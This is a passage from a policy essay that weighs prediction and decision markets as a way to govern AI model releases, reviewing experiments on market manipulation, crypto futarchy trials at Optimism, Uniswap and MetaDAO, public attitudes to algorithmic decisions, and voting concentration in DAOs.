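Deck and colleagues removed those restraints. Eight traders began each three-minute period with 300 units of experimental money and a hint like those in the previous experiment. Each hint in favour of 100 doubled the odds of that value, and each hint against it halved them. Five hints for and three against made the odds 4 to 1, so the price should have been 80. Forecasters watched the trading and divided 100 units between the two possible values. A proper scoring rule set their pay, so the split indicated how confident they were.

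In 16 of the 20 periods, a manipulator joined with 1,200 units, a third of all the money in the market. The manipulator knew the true value and earned nothing from trading. Their pay, up to $12.50 a period, depended only on how much the forecasters put on the wrong value. Traders and forecasters knew that a manipulator might be present, but not when.

In the session without manipulators, the average price in each period had a correlation of 0.69 with the price implied by all the hints together. In the session with manipulators, the correlation was 0.02. In a third session, the experimenters gave ordinary traders the same amount of extra money without adding a manipulator, and the correlation was 0.59, so the extra money does not explain the drop. Inexperienced forecasters would have done better to ignore the manipulated market, since they tended to put more on a value when it was wrong.

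Trading losses would not have driven these manipulators out, even if they had cared about losing money, because they made money in almost 70 percent of their periods. Their gains came at the expense of ordinary traders, who lost 9 percent on average. However, the manipulation left traces in trading volume, which was more than 50 percent higher when a manipulator was active. Manipulators took part in 57 percent of trades but placed only 22 percent of the offers to buy or sell, so the balance of outstanding offers still carried information, and the forecasters who earned the most relied on it. A company that had promised to follow the average price would have to ignore both trading volume and the balance of offers.

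Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each type, so all the forecasters in a session watched the same few traders, and another group of traders might have coped better. The market also worked poorly without a manipulator. Its price averaged 61 when the asset was worthless and 71 when it was worth 100. With a manipulator, the averages were 55 and 59. A rich manipulator obscured a signal that was already weak, and a market with a stronger signal might resist manipulation better.

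Fear of manipulation can also do harm. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) studied people acting as managers who could base their decisions on a market price. When manipulators were in the market, the managers made too little use of the information the price still contained. Suspicion also led to worse decisions when nobody was manipulating the market. The experienced forecasters in the previous experiment seem to have been similarly suspicious, because they tended to bet against price movements. The operator of a release market would have to keep manipulators out and also convince the company that it had done so.

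### Small trades in hundreds of live markets

Traders in laboratory experiments are usually new to each other and to the asset. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested real markets on Manifold, a website where users write questions and bet on them. Users traded in a play currency that they could convert into charitable donations at 100 units to the dollar. Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers selected 817 markets, many of them about AI, and randomly assigned each price to be pushed up by 5 percentage points, pushed down by 5 points or left alone. They excluded any market where a push that size would have cost more than 200 units ($2).

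Immediately after the trades, prices were about 10 points higher in the markets they had pushed up than in the markets they had pushed down, after adjusting for starting prices. The gap was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, so other traders had undone less than half of the distortion in two months.

Rasooly and Rozzi offer a model of why prices recover only partway. Suppose someone pushes the price from 50 to 55 cents. A trader who believes the event has a 70 percent chance now holds fewer contracts on it, one who believes 52 percent switches to betting against it, and one who believes 30 percent bets more heavily against it. All three bring the price down, but each has limited money and dislikes risk, so they stop before it gets back to 50. In a simulation with 11 traders who never changed their minds, the price recovered only about 40 percent of the way.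 It recovered less when traders treated the price as evidence, and not at all when they believed whatever the price implied.

The field results mostly fit this model. Markets with at least the median number of traders undid 33 percent of the push in a week, and smaller markets undid 17 percent. Markets on questions that also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, undid 47 percent, compared with 23 percent for the rest. This second difference could be due to chance. A market on one company's unreleased AI model would probably have no such outside forecast to correct its price.

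Prices could also be manipulated when traders had real money at stake. In a follow-up, Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by 4 points in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency exchangeable for dollars, at an average cost of $15.72. The distortion shrank over the six days for which they had full data, perhaps faster than in the main experiment, but did not disappear.

A distortion of this size could change the release decision. Suppose release really adds 8 percentage points of risk, and a launch partner pushes the release price down by 5 cents. If other traders undid a quarter of the push over the following week, the gap between the two markets would rise from 3 cents to about 4.3. That is still below the company's limit of 6 cents, so the company would release. The comparison is rough, since the Manifold markets had only 27 traders on average and a release market would probably attract more.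 The $2 limit also excluded many markets with prices near zero, where an incident contract would trade.

### Why the experiments disagree

The manipulators' budgets explain part of the difference. In the 2006 experiment, manipulators paid for their own losses, whereas those who succeeded in the laboratory had a third of the market's money and no reason to care about losing it. The launch partner is more like the successful manipulators, because it expected to lose very little by pushing the market compared with the value of the launch. The Manifold trades cost almost nothing, yet their effect lasted, probably because a 5-point move looked like an ordinary change of opinion. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a very large move would have been less convincing.

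The results also depended on what the other traders knew. The traders in the 2006 experiment could correct for manipulation because they knew its direction. In the later laboratory experiment, the manipulators pushed the price whichever way they thought would mislead people, and Manifold's users did not know that anyone was running an experiment. In the release market, everyone would know that the company's partners wanted a low price. That should help traders correct for manipulation, although a fall in the price could still reflect good news about the model, and a rival might be pushing the price up.

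Traders who agree about the right price are harder to fool. When the economist Colin Camerer placed and then cancelled large bets on racehorses, the effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that racegoers broadly agree about what a horse's odds should be because races happen repeatedly. People disagree far more about the chance of a serious AI incident.

Finally, the experiments differ in how people used the price. Nobody acted on it in the 2006 experiment. Oprea's observers only had to say which of two values was more likely, so a manipulator who moved the price from 90 to 60 would have gained nothing. Much smaller changes could mislead forecasters who had to say how confident they were, and could likewise mislead a company with a 6-cent limit. The release market would also give traders less reward for correcting a distorted price than any of these experiments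 did. In all the experiments, traders who corrected the price kept their contracts until the asset paid out, but *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out that a decision market voids trades on the losing option.

The laboratory successes are therefore weak evidence that a release market would be safe. In those experiments, traders resisted manipulators who were short of money or easy to predict, but an AI launch worth tens of millions of dollars would attract manipulators who were well funded and hard to predict.

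### The same rule, chosen or imposed

Farmers are less likely to break irrigation rules they wrote themselves, and Swiss cantons with more democratic participation have less tax evasion. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, cite both findings as signs that having a say changes how people behave. But communities that write their own rules may have been more cooperative from the start, so the economists designed an experiment to separate the effect of choosing a rule from the effect of who chooses it.

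They put 276 students at Brown University into anonymous groups of four. In each round, every student played the following game with another member chosen at random. The table shows the student's own points, and 50 points were worth one dollar.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Student cooperates | 50 | 10 |
| Student defects | 60, or 48 with the fine | 40 |

Without a fine, defecting always earned more points, and by the tenth round only about 7 percent of students were cooperating. The groups then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperating partner. With the fine, cooperating earns 2 points more than defecting if the partner cooperates but 30 points less if the partner defects, so it is worthwhile only for students who are at least about 94 percent sure their partner will cooperate.

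After the vote, a computer randomly selected whether the ballots would count. If they didn't, it imposed or withheld the fine at random. The students learned whether their votes had counted and whether the fine applied, then played ten more rounds. Because everyone had voted, Dal Bó and colleagues could compare students who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but differed in whether their group or the computer had chosen it. The next table shows how many cooperated in the first round after the vote.

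| | Group chose the fine | Computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Students who voted for it | 82% | 58% |
| Students who voted against it | 41% | 42% |

Supporters of the fine responded to it much more strongly when their group had chosen it. Dal Bó and colleagues calculate that, for a mix of voters like that in the groups that adopted the fine, cooperation rose by 36 percentage points when the fine was imposed and by 50 when the group chose it. The 14-point difference is the effect of having chosen the rule. Opponents of the fine at first behaved the same way whether it was chosen or imposed. In some later rounds they cooperated more in groups that had chosen it, partly because their partners were more cooperative.

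A winning vote also reveals that other people in the group support the fine, and this information, rather than the vote itself, might be the reason to trust them. To test this, the researchers ran sessions with 148 new students and told each group whether at least two or at most two members had voted for the fine. Supporters who knew that at least two had voted for it, but whose fine came from the computer, cooperated 62.5 percent of the time, well below 82 percent. By these figures, the information explains only about a fifth of the effect.

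Some of the other results are less clear. Among groups that had split two against two, where chance alone decided what happened, cooperation over the last ten rounds was 52 percent when the votes counted and 44 percent when the computer imposed the fine. There were only 11 such groups, so the difference could easily be luck. The effect among supporters also came almost entirely from students with lower scores on the maths section of the SAT, the American college entrance test. Among them, 86 percent cooperated if their group had chosen the fine and 38 percent if the computer had, compared with 77 and 76 percent of students with higher scores.

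The experiment also gives some support to people who distrust voters. Almost half of the students voted against a fine that made cooperation possible, and those with higher maths scores were more likely to vote for it. In a review of related experiments, Dal Bó reports that people's willingness to vote for efficient rules may depend on how well they understand their situation. He also reports that several studies have found that democracy directly changes behaviour.

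The published figures make it possible to weigh these two effects against each other. If a wise authority had imposed the fine on everyone, whatever they wanted, 50 percent of students would have cooperated in the next round, judging by the groups on which the computer imposed it. In groups whose votes counted, including those that rejected the fine, only 43 percent did. Over all ten rounds, however, cooperation was slightly higher in the voting groups, at 37 percent compared with 33 percent. With so few groups, neither difference means much, but the benefit of having a say was apparently large enough to make up for many groups choosing the worse rule.

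This matters most for AI decisions that need other people's cooperation. A company can hold back a model without anyone's help, but a rule that hospitals must report AI-assisted attacks, or that developers must not remove a model's safeguards, works only if many people follow it when nobody is checking. Dal Bó and colleagues think their results apply best to villages, workplaces and other small groups, and are unsure whether they extend to a nation. One voter among millions may feel much less responsible for the result than one voter among four.

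The alternative to voting in this experiment was also a random draw, which gives people no reason to respect the outcome. A market that had forecast incidents accurately for years would give them some reason. The students' behaviour therefore doesn't show that people would resist a rule chosen by a good forecasting method.

### How people judge decisions made by machines

Survey experiments compare votes or officials with something closer to a forecasting mechanism, though they record what people say instead of what they do. In the 2020 study of European Union decisions discussed earlier, 572 people in Germany read a description of how the EU sets its budget. In one version, politicians decided. In another, an AI system decided alone, using all available data to deliver the best results. In a third, the system made proposals and politicians passed them. All three versions showed the same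 budget.

Respondents rated the AI system below the politicians on all three sources of legitimacy. On a five-point scale, it scored about half a point lower for giving citizens a say and a third of a point lower for the fairness of the process. Respondents were also less willing to accept the same budget when the system had chosen it. When politicians made the final decision, respondents judged the process and the results about as favourably as when politicians acted alone, but they still thought citizens had less say.

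The politicians also scored only 1.9 out of 5 for giving citizens a say. So respondents preferred politicians to the machine even though they didn't think politicians listened to the public. The sample was better educated than the German population, and people may react differently to a real decision in which they have something to lose.

Later work is consistent with this. *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) asked 1,205 German citizens about decisions on where to build wind turbines. Participants rated decisions made by people alone slightly higher for public input than decisions made with AI support, but their judgements of the process and the results did not detectably differ. Presenting energy as a matter of national security did not detectably change these judgements. This gives little support to the idea that the public will accept less of a say in an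 emergency, although reading about a threat is much milder than facing one. In a smaller experiment with 164 people, reported in *LEGIT OR NOT?* (Sanchez Velez, 2025), a master's thesis on Dutch local government, participants saw decisions by algorithms as less legitimate when the task was complex and when there was no human supervision.

If people judge markets as they judge algorithms, they would be more willing to accept a market price that informs an accountable decision-maker than one that determines the decision. But they might accept a market more readily than a machine because it consists of people, or less readily because those people are trying to make money. None of the three surveys included a public vote or a panel of experts, so we cannot tell from them whether people object to machines in particular or to any decision-maker they did not elect.

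### A comparison that is still missing

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people see a betting mechanism as more or less legitimate than a vote. Inclusive.AI, an experiment covered later, compared ways of voting on AI behaviour but did not include betting. Among market studies, the study of suspicious managers comes closest, but it measured whether they trusted the market price as information, not whether they thought the price should determine decisions.

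Existing designs could fill the gap fairly easily. In the cooperation game, a small decision market could choose the fine in some groups, while a vote or a random draw chose it in others. If students cooperated as much under the market's choice as under their own vote, the benefit of voting might come from knowing that the rule was not arbitrary. If they cooperated only as much as under the random draw, that would suggest accuracy cannot replace having a say. The experiment could also vary who trades, since trading gives the four players a kind of participation they would not have if the traders were wealthy outsiders.

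A survey could describe the same AI release and outcome to every respondent, but vary whether the decision came from executives, a citizens' panel, a public vote or a market. Some respondents would read that the market had an excellent record and others that it had no record, and some would read that richer traders had more influence. The most useful answers would come from people who disagreed with the decision, because people who get what they want have little reason to ask who chose it.

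## Field trials of decisions made by forecasters

A few crypto organisations have let forecasters award grants, approve token sales and close down projects, and have usually carried out the forecasters' decisions. Many participants had a stake in the result, as a launch partner would in the release example. But nearly all of these decisions were about money, and anyone could look up the results in dollars a few months later, whereas the effects of an AI release are much harder to measure.

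### A contest between forecasters and a council

Optimism develops software for a group of blockchains called the Superchain, and a council of experts normally awards some of its grants. In March 2025, Optimism asked the council and a decision market to each choose five projects from the same list of 22. Each chosen project would receive 100,000 OP, Optimism's token. The goal was to increase total value locked, which is the dollar value of the crypto that users deposit in the projects' software.

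Each project had its own market, with an estimate of how much its deposits would grow over 84 days if it received a grant. Forecasters who thought the estimate was too low bought "up" tokens, which raised it, and those who thought it was too high bought "down" tokens, which lowered it. The five projects with the highest estimates received grants. Optimism gave each forecaster a basic allowance of play money to trade with, gave more to those with a record of taking part in its governance, and promised real OP tokens to the most accurate forecasters.

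Free money attracted bots, and the organisers removed 4,122 suspected ones, about nine in ten of all sign-ups, according to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*. The remaining 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades. Optimism had expected more of its regular participants to take part, because they started with more play money and knew the subject, but 88.6 percent of the forecasters were new to its governance. The table shows the top six projects on each side.

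| Rank | Forecasters' choice | Forecast growth | Council's choice | Council's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rocket Pool | $59 million | Extra Finance | 34 |
| 2 | SuperForm | $48 million | Rocket Pool | 27 |
| 3 | Balancer & Beets | $47 million | SuperForm | 26 |
| 4 | Avantis | $44 million | Gyroscope | 19 |
| 5 | Polynomial | $41.2 million | Reservoir | 17 |
| 6 | Silo | $41.2 million | Balancer & Beets | 16 |

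Over the 84 days, the forecasters' five picks gained about $32.5 million more in deposits than the council's five. Both sides had picked Rocket Pool and SuperForm, so the whole difference came from the other three projects on each list. Most of it came from Balancer & Beets, which the forecasters had picked and the council had ranked sixth, one point behind Reservoir.

A comparison this small is weak evidence about which method is better, because the forecasters would have come out ahead half the time even if the two were equally good. The forecasters chose the two best performers across both lists, but also the worst. Optimism suggests that they may have been more willing than a committee to bet on risky projects. That may be an advantage in awarding grants, where a failure costs one grant, but it would be a serious fault in deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

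### Good picks, bad forecasts

The forecasters expected their five picks to gain a total of about $239 million, but they gained about $31 million. This may not matter for grants, since a market that overestimates every project by the same factor still ranks them correctly. But the release decision depends on the size of the forecast. If traders overestimated the added risk by as large a factor, they would forecast a true gap of 1 percentage point as almost 8, and the company would hold back a model that was well within its 6-point limit.

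Play money is one likely cause. Forecasters risked none of their own money and only the best won prizes, so a risky guess could make more sense than a careful estimate. Optimism also suspects that the 50 million play tokens it used to start the markets gave people a misleading reference point. The top ten forecasts all fell between $37 million and $59 million.

The projects had their own reason to inflate the forecasts, since higher forecasts could help them win grants. Anyone could sign up, including a project's staff and supporters, and raise its forecast at no real cost. Optimism mentions this possibility but doesn't report how often it happened. Whoever was responsible, the forecasts were substantially higher than the projects' own estimates.

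To imitate a real market, in which people who know more tend to bet more, Optimism gave established participants larger balances. It thanked Hanson for his advice on this. But the larger balances reflected people's positions in Optimism's governance rather than their forecasting records, and the contest had only one round, so money had no time to move toward the better forecasters.

The question was also a poor guide to who should get the money. Forecasters predicted how much a project would grow with a grant, but not without one, so a project that was going to grow anyway could win.

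A separate study, Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, tried to measure what the forecasters' grants had achieved by comparing projects just above and just below the cutoff. The forecasts for Polynomial, in fifth place, and Silo, in sixth, differed by less than a tenth of a percent, so a later difference between such projects might be due to the grant. The funded projects appeared to grow more, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for each project's earlier growth, going back to December.

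This is weak evidence that the grants failed, because many of the "unfunded" projects had received money too. No project could receive two grants, so the council's share went to projects that the forecasters had not funded. Four of the five projects just below the forecasters' cutoff (Silo, Extra Finance, Reservoir and Gyroscope, ranked sixth, seventh, eighth and tenth) therefore received the same 100,000 OP as the projects above it. Optimism lists spillover between the groups among its caveats, but an overlap this large makes the comparison close to useless.

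### "We are not traders"

A council member objected on Optimism's forum that the council made a "poor control group". The council normally studies detailed plans for spending a grant, but this time it had little more than names on a spreadsheet. The member had left part of the ballot blank. Two of the council's picks apparently could not gain deposits under the contest's definition. The member suggested comparing the forecasters with a random draw from the list.

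The Optimism Foundation replied that it had let the council run its side of the contest however it chose and had advised it to proceed as usual, which would have meant asking for fuller applications. Whoever was at fault, the contest did not compare forecasters with the council's normal work. The random draw was a good idea because it would have cost little and shown whether either side could beat chance.

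In the forum discussion of *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, someone preparing the council's next budget later complained that "we are not traders". The commenter said that Balancer & Beets had lost deposits when measured in ether, a major cryptocurrency. Suppose a project holds 10,000 ether, users withdraw 1,000, and the price of ether rises from $2,000 to $2,600. The dollar value of the project's deposits rises from $20 million to $23.4 million, and the contest counts this as growth despite the withdrawal.

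The comment also says that the council had given Balancer & Beets a low score because its plan for using the tokens was inefficient. The council had an obvious reason to reject a measure on which it had just lost, but the problem with exchange rates is real. Rocket Pool, the forecasters' favourite and the council's second choice, also shows a problem with the measure. Its deposits on the Superchain stayed at zero, but it had apparently planned to promote the use of its token there, which the contest did not count as deposits in Rocket Pool itself.

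### A follow-up with real money

The Uniswap Foundation, which supports a large crypto exchange, ran a trial in July 2025 with Butter, the company that had built Optimism's markets. This time, forecasters had to risk real money. Four lending projects competed for $100,000. *Piloting Conditional Funding Markets for Unichain Growth* (Geer, 2025) reports that 29 forecasters traded a little over $70,000 in five days, and that Morpho won. Morpho's deposits averaged $207 million over the following 30 days, 11.8 percent more than expected.

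That is far more accurate than the forecasts in Optimism's contest, and real stakes may have helped. The task was also easier, since forecasters predicted total deposits instead of growth, and only one month ahead. One project's result is not enough to show how much each of these differences mattered.

The foundation described the rule for choosing the winner in two ways. *Conditional Funding Markets Launch for Unichain Lending Protocols* (Geer, 2025) said the grant would go to the project with the highest forecast, while the later case study says it went to the project with the largest gap between its forecasts with and without funding. These rules can lead to different winners. Suppose traders expect one project to reach $185 million with a grant and $180 million without it, and another to reach $60 million with it and $30 million without. The first project has the highest forecast, but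 the grant would add only $5 million to it, compared with $30 million to the second. The gap is the better rule for awarding a grant, though nobody can fully check it afterwards.

Geer also reports that insiders had more influence than the foundation expected, but doesn't explain what they did. The prize was larger than the total value of the trades, so a project could have had good reason to push up its own forecast. Few forecasters took part, partly because deposits were hard to predict.

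According to *Announcing New Grant to Butter for Conditional Funding Markets*, the Uniswap Foundation originally planned for the first version to be advisory, with staff handing out the money. The foundation committed $250,000 to Butter's work (Uniswap Foundation, 2025), two and a half times the grant that the market awarded, though running more markets would spread that cost. A second round, worth $800,000, was due in August, but Geer's September case study covers only the first round and discusses ways to limit insider influence in future ones.

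### MetaDAO and the trader with $250,000

MetaDAO has used real money since it launched on the Solana blockchain in November 2023, and it measures success by the price of its own token, META. Traders exchange META for dollars in a pass market and a fail market. Helius' *Futarchy and Governance* describes the early version, in which a proposal passed if the average price over ten days was more than 5 percent higher in the pass market than in the fail market.

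With this design, nobody has to wait for an outcome or measure one, because a trader whose trade takes effect ends up with tokens or dollars. The disadvantage is that no later event shows whether the decision was right.

MetaDAO's best-known success was stopping a trader named Ben Hawkins from buying its tokens at a discount in early 2024. Hawkins proposed to buy 1,500 new META at $33.33 each when the market price was $55 to $60. He then used $250,000 to bid up the price in the pass market. MetaDAO's pseudonymous founder, Proph3t, says in Behind The Screen with Gramajo's *Revolutionizing Governance* that other traders sold to Hawkins at these high prices because they expected to buy back more cheaply if the proposal passed. Their sales kept the average price down, and the proposal failed.

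Proph3t often says that Hawkins "spent" the money, but Hawkins got it back under the rules when the proposal failed. In Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*, Proph3t says that Hawkins put "that money, or a decent amount of it" into the pass market, so the sum is uncertain. Proph3t also has an interest in the story, since he and Nallok proposed in *Financially Align Proph3t and Nallok with MetaDAO's success* that MetaDAO pay them in tokens as its market value rose. Anyone could check the trades on the public blockchain, but no published analysis appears to have done so. Helius repeats the story without transaction records, and the trading totals in Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* (2025) begin in May 2024, after the attempt.

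Even if every detail is true, the episode was an easy test. The cheap tokens would have gained Hawkins about $40,000 at most. Proph3t describes bids at double the market price. If Hawkins had spent the whole $250,000 at that price and succeeded, he would have held tokens worth only $125,000, a loss about three times as large as his gain. By contrast, the launch partner in the release example could expect to lose $140,000 for a launch worth $30 million.

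Helius gives two more examples of traders resisting wealthy outsiders, and neither is convincing. In *Proposal 8*, by Hawkins and 0xNallok, Hawkins offered to buy $100,000 of META at the average price in the pass market or $200, whichever was higher. The market price was then about $696, so he would probably have paid close to the going rate. The investment firm Pantera offered $100 per token, but according to Delphi Digital's *MetaDAO Initiates Dutch Auction*, its interest helped push the price above $1,000 before traders rejected the offer. Traders needed no special insight to refuse about a tenth of the market price.

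### Who trades, and what they approve

Few people take part in a typical decision. Traders rejected a plan to exchange $150,000 for another token after 53 users had made 688 trades, according to ChainCatcher's *The proposal of the Solana ecological governance experimental project MetaDAO*. Galaxy counted 10,318 trades on MetaDAO between May 2024 and early 2025, worth $2.26 million, or about $219 each. It sees the small trades as a sign that smaller participants are gaining influence. But the 53 users averaged 13 trades each, so someone who makes small trades may still trade a large amount in total. Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* reports that decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs by October 2026.

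The clearest case of traders making a good decision was in October 2025. Two venture capital firms, DBA and Variant, wanted to buy $6 million of new META tokens at 30 to 40 percent below the market price, and MetaDAO's small team wanted the money to fund its work. At a 35 percent discount, the firms would have received tokens worth about $9.2 million, at existing holders' expense. Traders rejected the sale after more than $878,800 of trading, and META rose by over 16 percent, according to The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal*. A co-founder of DBA later admitted that the discount had been too large.

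The same month, traders approved a different plan, to sell up to 2 million META and disclose every deal within 24 hours. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* records that it raised $10 million. So traders overruled the team on a bad deal without cutting off its funding, as supporters of futarchy would hope.

That question was easy to judge by token price, though, because holders only had to notice that someone wanted to buy their property at a discount. Pine Analytics, in *The Bull Case for $META*, finds that traders usually reject purchases below the market price and almost always approve increases in a team's spending. The rejections protect holders, but the approvals are harder to judge because nobody knows how the projects would have done on smaller budgets.

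### Decisions that affected other people

Some decisions in 2026 had larger effects on people outside the market. Ranger Finance, a trading platform, raised $8 million through MetaDAO in January. In March, token holders accused its team of misstating its 2025 revenue and proposed that the remaining money be returned to them. The proposal passed after three days of trading, and MetaDAO withdrew $5.04 million to redistribute, according to SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance Liquidation Divides Opinions on Futarchic Markets*. Supporters said this protected investors from a team that had failed to deliver, while critics said it let poorly informed traders force a bad outcome.

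In May, Ranger's co-founder Barrett Williams announced that the company was closing and could not fully pay its staff and suppliers. "The outcome is that people went unpaid," Williams wrote, as quoted in SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance Winds Down After Delayed Funding, Treasury Liquidation & Drift Exploit*. Williams also blamed a fundraising delay and the hacking of another platform, Drift, so the market's decision was only one cause. But the token price reflected the decision's value to token holders, and unpaid wages did not lower that price. A bankruptcy court, by contrast, would normally pay staff and suppliers before shareholders.

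A dispute over the Zinc project shows that traders also depend on other people to carry out their decisions. In June, traders approved an offer to buy out holders of ZKFG, a token connected to Zinc, but nobody executed it, because the terms were unclear and the blockchain instructions were invalid. Zinc, which had changed its business completely since raising money through MetaDAO, opposed a revised offer. Solana Compass' *ZINC Blocks MetaDAO Buyout Proposal as Governance Dispute Heads to Private Talks* reports that the two sides began negotiating in private.

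A third proposal, for a buyout, came from a group that held about 65 percent of the circulating tokens, and it passed on 20 June after $647,450 of trading. The closing prices were 16.14 cents if the proposal passed and 15.45 cents if it failed. Solana Compass' *MetaDAO's Futarchy Just Executed Its First Onchain Take-Private as ZKFG-008 Passes* (2026) treats the gap as the value that traders put on the buyout.

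The prices are odd, however, because the buyout would pay holders only 15 cents per token. Traders were offering 16.14 cents, and the payout was also less than the token was supposedly worth without the deal. Some traders may have hoped for a share of leftover funds, or expected the buyers to fail to produce the money. The group behind the proposal also had a reason to prop up the pass price, a tactic that *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes. The closing prices alone cannot show which explanation is right.

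MetaDAO's token holders make all its decisions through markets, but Blockworks notes that any three of its six keyholders can together manage its keys and overrides. An AI company would probably want a similar safeguard, and choosing the keyholders would raise the same problem as choosing gatekeepers.

### What a price can stand for

Proph3t said in Blockworks' *MetaDAO is making markets into its government* that the goal of a decision process is to make good decisions, "not necessarily to incorporate the most people". On *Behind The Screen with Gramajo*, he said experience had convinced him that token price works better than other measures. Under an ordinary token vote, someone with 51 percent of the tokens could take the whole treasury, but in MetaDAO's markets, a proposal's supporters must pay above the market rate to buy out opponents who want to sell.

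This answers the complaint that the majority can impose its will on other token holders, who can leave with compensation. But it protects only people who own something they can sell. A patient whose hospital might lose power because of an AI release has no token, and nobody has to compensate the patient before releasing the model.

The nearest equivalent for an AI company would be its share price. Suppose a company can earn $200 million by releasing a model now, but the release adds 5 percentage points to the risk of an incident that would cost the public $10 billion. The expected public loss is $500 million. If the company would have to pay a tenth of the damage, its shareholders expect to lose $50 million from the added risk and gain $150 million overall. Release would therefore raise the share price, even though the expected damage is more than twice the profit.

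A law that made the company pay for all the damage would reverse the result, as long as the company could afford to pay. The share price would then be a better guide to public harm, but only because a legislature had first decided what counted as harm and who was responsible for it.

A gain of $150 million would also have a tiny effect on the price. It is 0.03 percent of the company's value, a hundredth of the 3 percent gap that Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* mentions as a threshold. Blockworks concludes that these markets are useful only for decisions large enough to move the price, and gives changing a DAO's mascot as an example of one that isn't. Most choices about how a model behaves, such as when it should refuse a medical question, would probably affect a large company's share price little more than a mascot change would.

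Deposits have a different weakness because they measure how much people use a product, as the number of weekly users does for an AI company. A model that refuses to help with attacks may lose customers to one that doesn't, so its refusals would count against it in a market that forecast user numbers.

A count of serious incidents is closer to what the public cares about, but defining a serious incident involves value judgements. Strnad points out that a handful of people may make those judgements even when a DAO approves the question by vote. In Optimism's contest, staff recommended the candidate projects, and launch delays and the end of a governance season determined the 84-day period. An AI company that similarly based the period on its product schedule could exclude harms that take longer to appear.

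People can also manipulate the measured outcome. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) examines contracts on Polymarket, a large prediction-market site, that paid out according to whether an asset's price ended above a set level. Some traders pushed the asset's price across that level just before the contracts settled. The study identifies 821 accounts, out of about 243,000, that made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods and broke even the rest of the time. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in those periods. After Polymarket began settling the contracts on an average price, most signs of manipulation disappeared.

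Averaging a market's price over time helps counter brief attempts to manipulate it. But an AI company could still record an attack as ordinary hacking, so a contract that pays out based on incidents would need a judge who is independent of the company and the traders and has access to the company's logs.

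## Voting records of token-governed organisations

Most DAOs decide by token vote, and their records cover far more decisions than have been made using markets. Token voting, like stake-weighted forecasting, gives people influence in proportion to their money, but it does not adjust that influence for how accurate their judgments have been. A holder who has backed ten bad proposals and kept their tokens has just as many votes on the eleventh. The records are therefore good evidence of what happens when people can buy influence, but not of how much it would help to score their forecasts as well.

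### Who votes

*Centralized Governance in Decentralized Organizations* (Cong, Rabetti and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,988 proposals in 216 DAOs on Snapshot, a website where many DAOs hold their votes. On average, token holders cast 6.3 percent of the votes they were entitled to, compared with 70 to 80 percent at ordinary companies. The median was 2.2 percent, and a few proposals with high turnout raised the average. The sample included only the quarter of each DAO's proposals that drew the most votes, so turnout on a typical proposal was probably even lower.

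Turnout figures vary widely between studies, mostly because researchers divide by different totals. Suppose a DAO has issued 100 million tokens. Its treasury holds 60 million, which are never used to vote, other holders have registered 20 million for voting, and 5 million are voted on a proposal. Turnout is 5 percent of all tokens, 12.5 percent of tokens outside the treasury and 25 percent of registered tokens. If a single fund cast all 5 million votes, the share of holders who voted would be close to zero.

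*Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) applied two of these measures to a sample of 54 DAOs in October 2026, comparing votes with the total supply of tokens, and the number of voters with the number of registered delegates, who cast votes lent to them by token holders. *Democracy for DAOs* (Okutan, Schmid and Pignolet, 2025) studied 14 DAOs on the Internet Computer, a blockchain network, and compared votes with the voting power of tokens that holders had locked up to vote.

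| Study | Votes or voters compared with | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cong and colleagues | Votes that holders were entitled to cast | 6.3% | 2.2% |
| Madhwal and colleagues | All tokens | 9.4% | 4.3% |
| Madhwal and colleagues | Registered delegates | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| Okutan and colleagues | Voting power of locked tokens | 64% | – |

The 64 percent excludes everyone who never locked up any tokens. The Internet Computer also pays people to vote and lets them set their votes to follow other holders automatically, so someone who chose whom to follow a year ago and has not looked since still counts as voting. (One of the three researchers works at DFINITY, which develops the network.) Rewards and automatic voting may well raise turnout, but the figure is weak evidence of how many people considered each proposal. An AI company that let token holders vote on releases could truthfully report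 high or low turnout from the same ballots, depending on whom it counted.

### How few people decide

On the proposals Cong and colleagues studied, the top tenth of voters cast 76.2 percent of the votes, and the largest voter cast 37.5 percent on average. Madhwal and colleagues found similar concentration among delegates in the 52 DAOs with the necessary data. The largest delegate held 45 percent of delegated votes on average, and in the median DAO two delegates together held a majority. In 24 of the 38 DAOs where they could make the comparison, the largest delegate alone had enough votes to meet the quorum, the minimum number that must be cast for a decision to count.

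A delegate with 45 percent may represent hundreds of small holders, and the percentages are shares of delegated votes, not of all tokens. Delegates who together hold a majority may also disagree. But one person can own more than one address, so control may be more concentrated than it looks. It can also extend across organisations. *Concentration in governance control across decentralized finance protocols* (Eisermann, Campajola and colleagues, 2025) found that some addresses, mostly belonging to institutions or blockchain software, held large shares of the tokens in several projects.

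Whoever writes a proposal has influence beyond their own tokens. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier, 2026) analysed 127,281 Snapshot proposals and found that the option the proposer voted for received a share of the vote 58.8 percentage points higher than other options, after allowing for the option's wording and place in the list. In proposals where both the proposer and other people voted, the advantage was 45.6 points. Removing the proposer's own votes reduced it to 29.7 points, so about a third of that advantage came from proposers' own votes.

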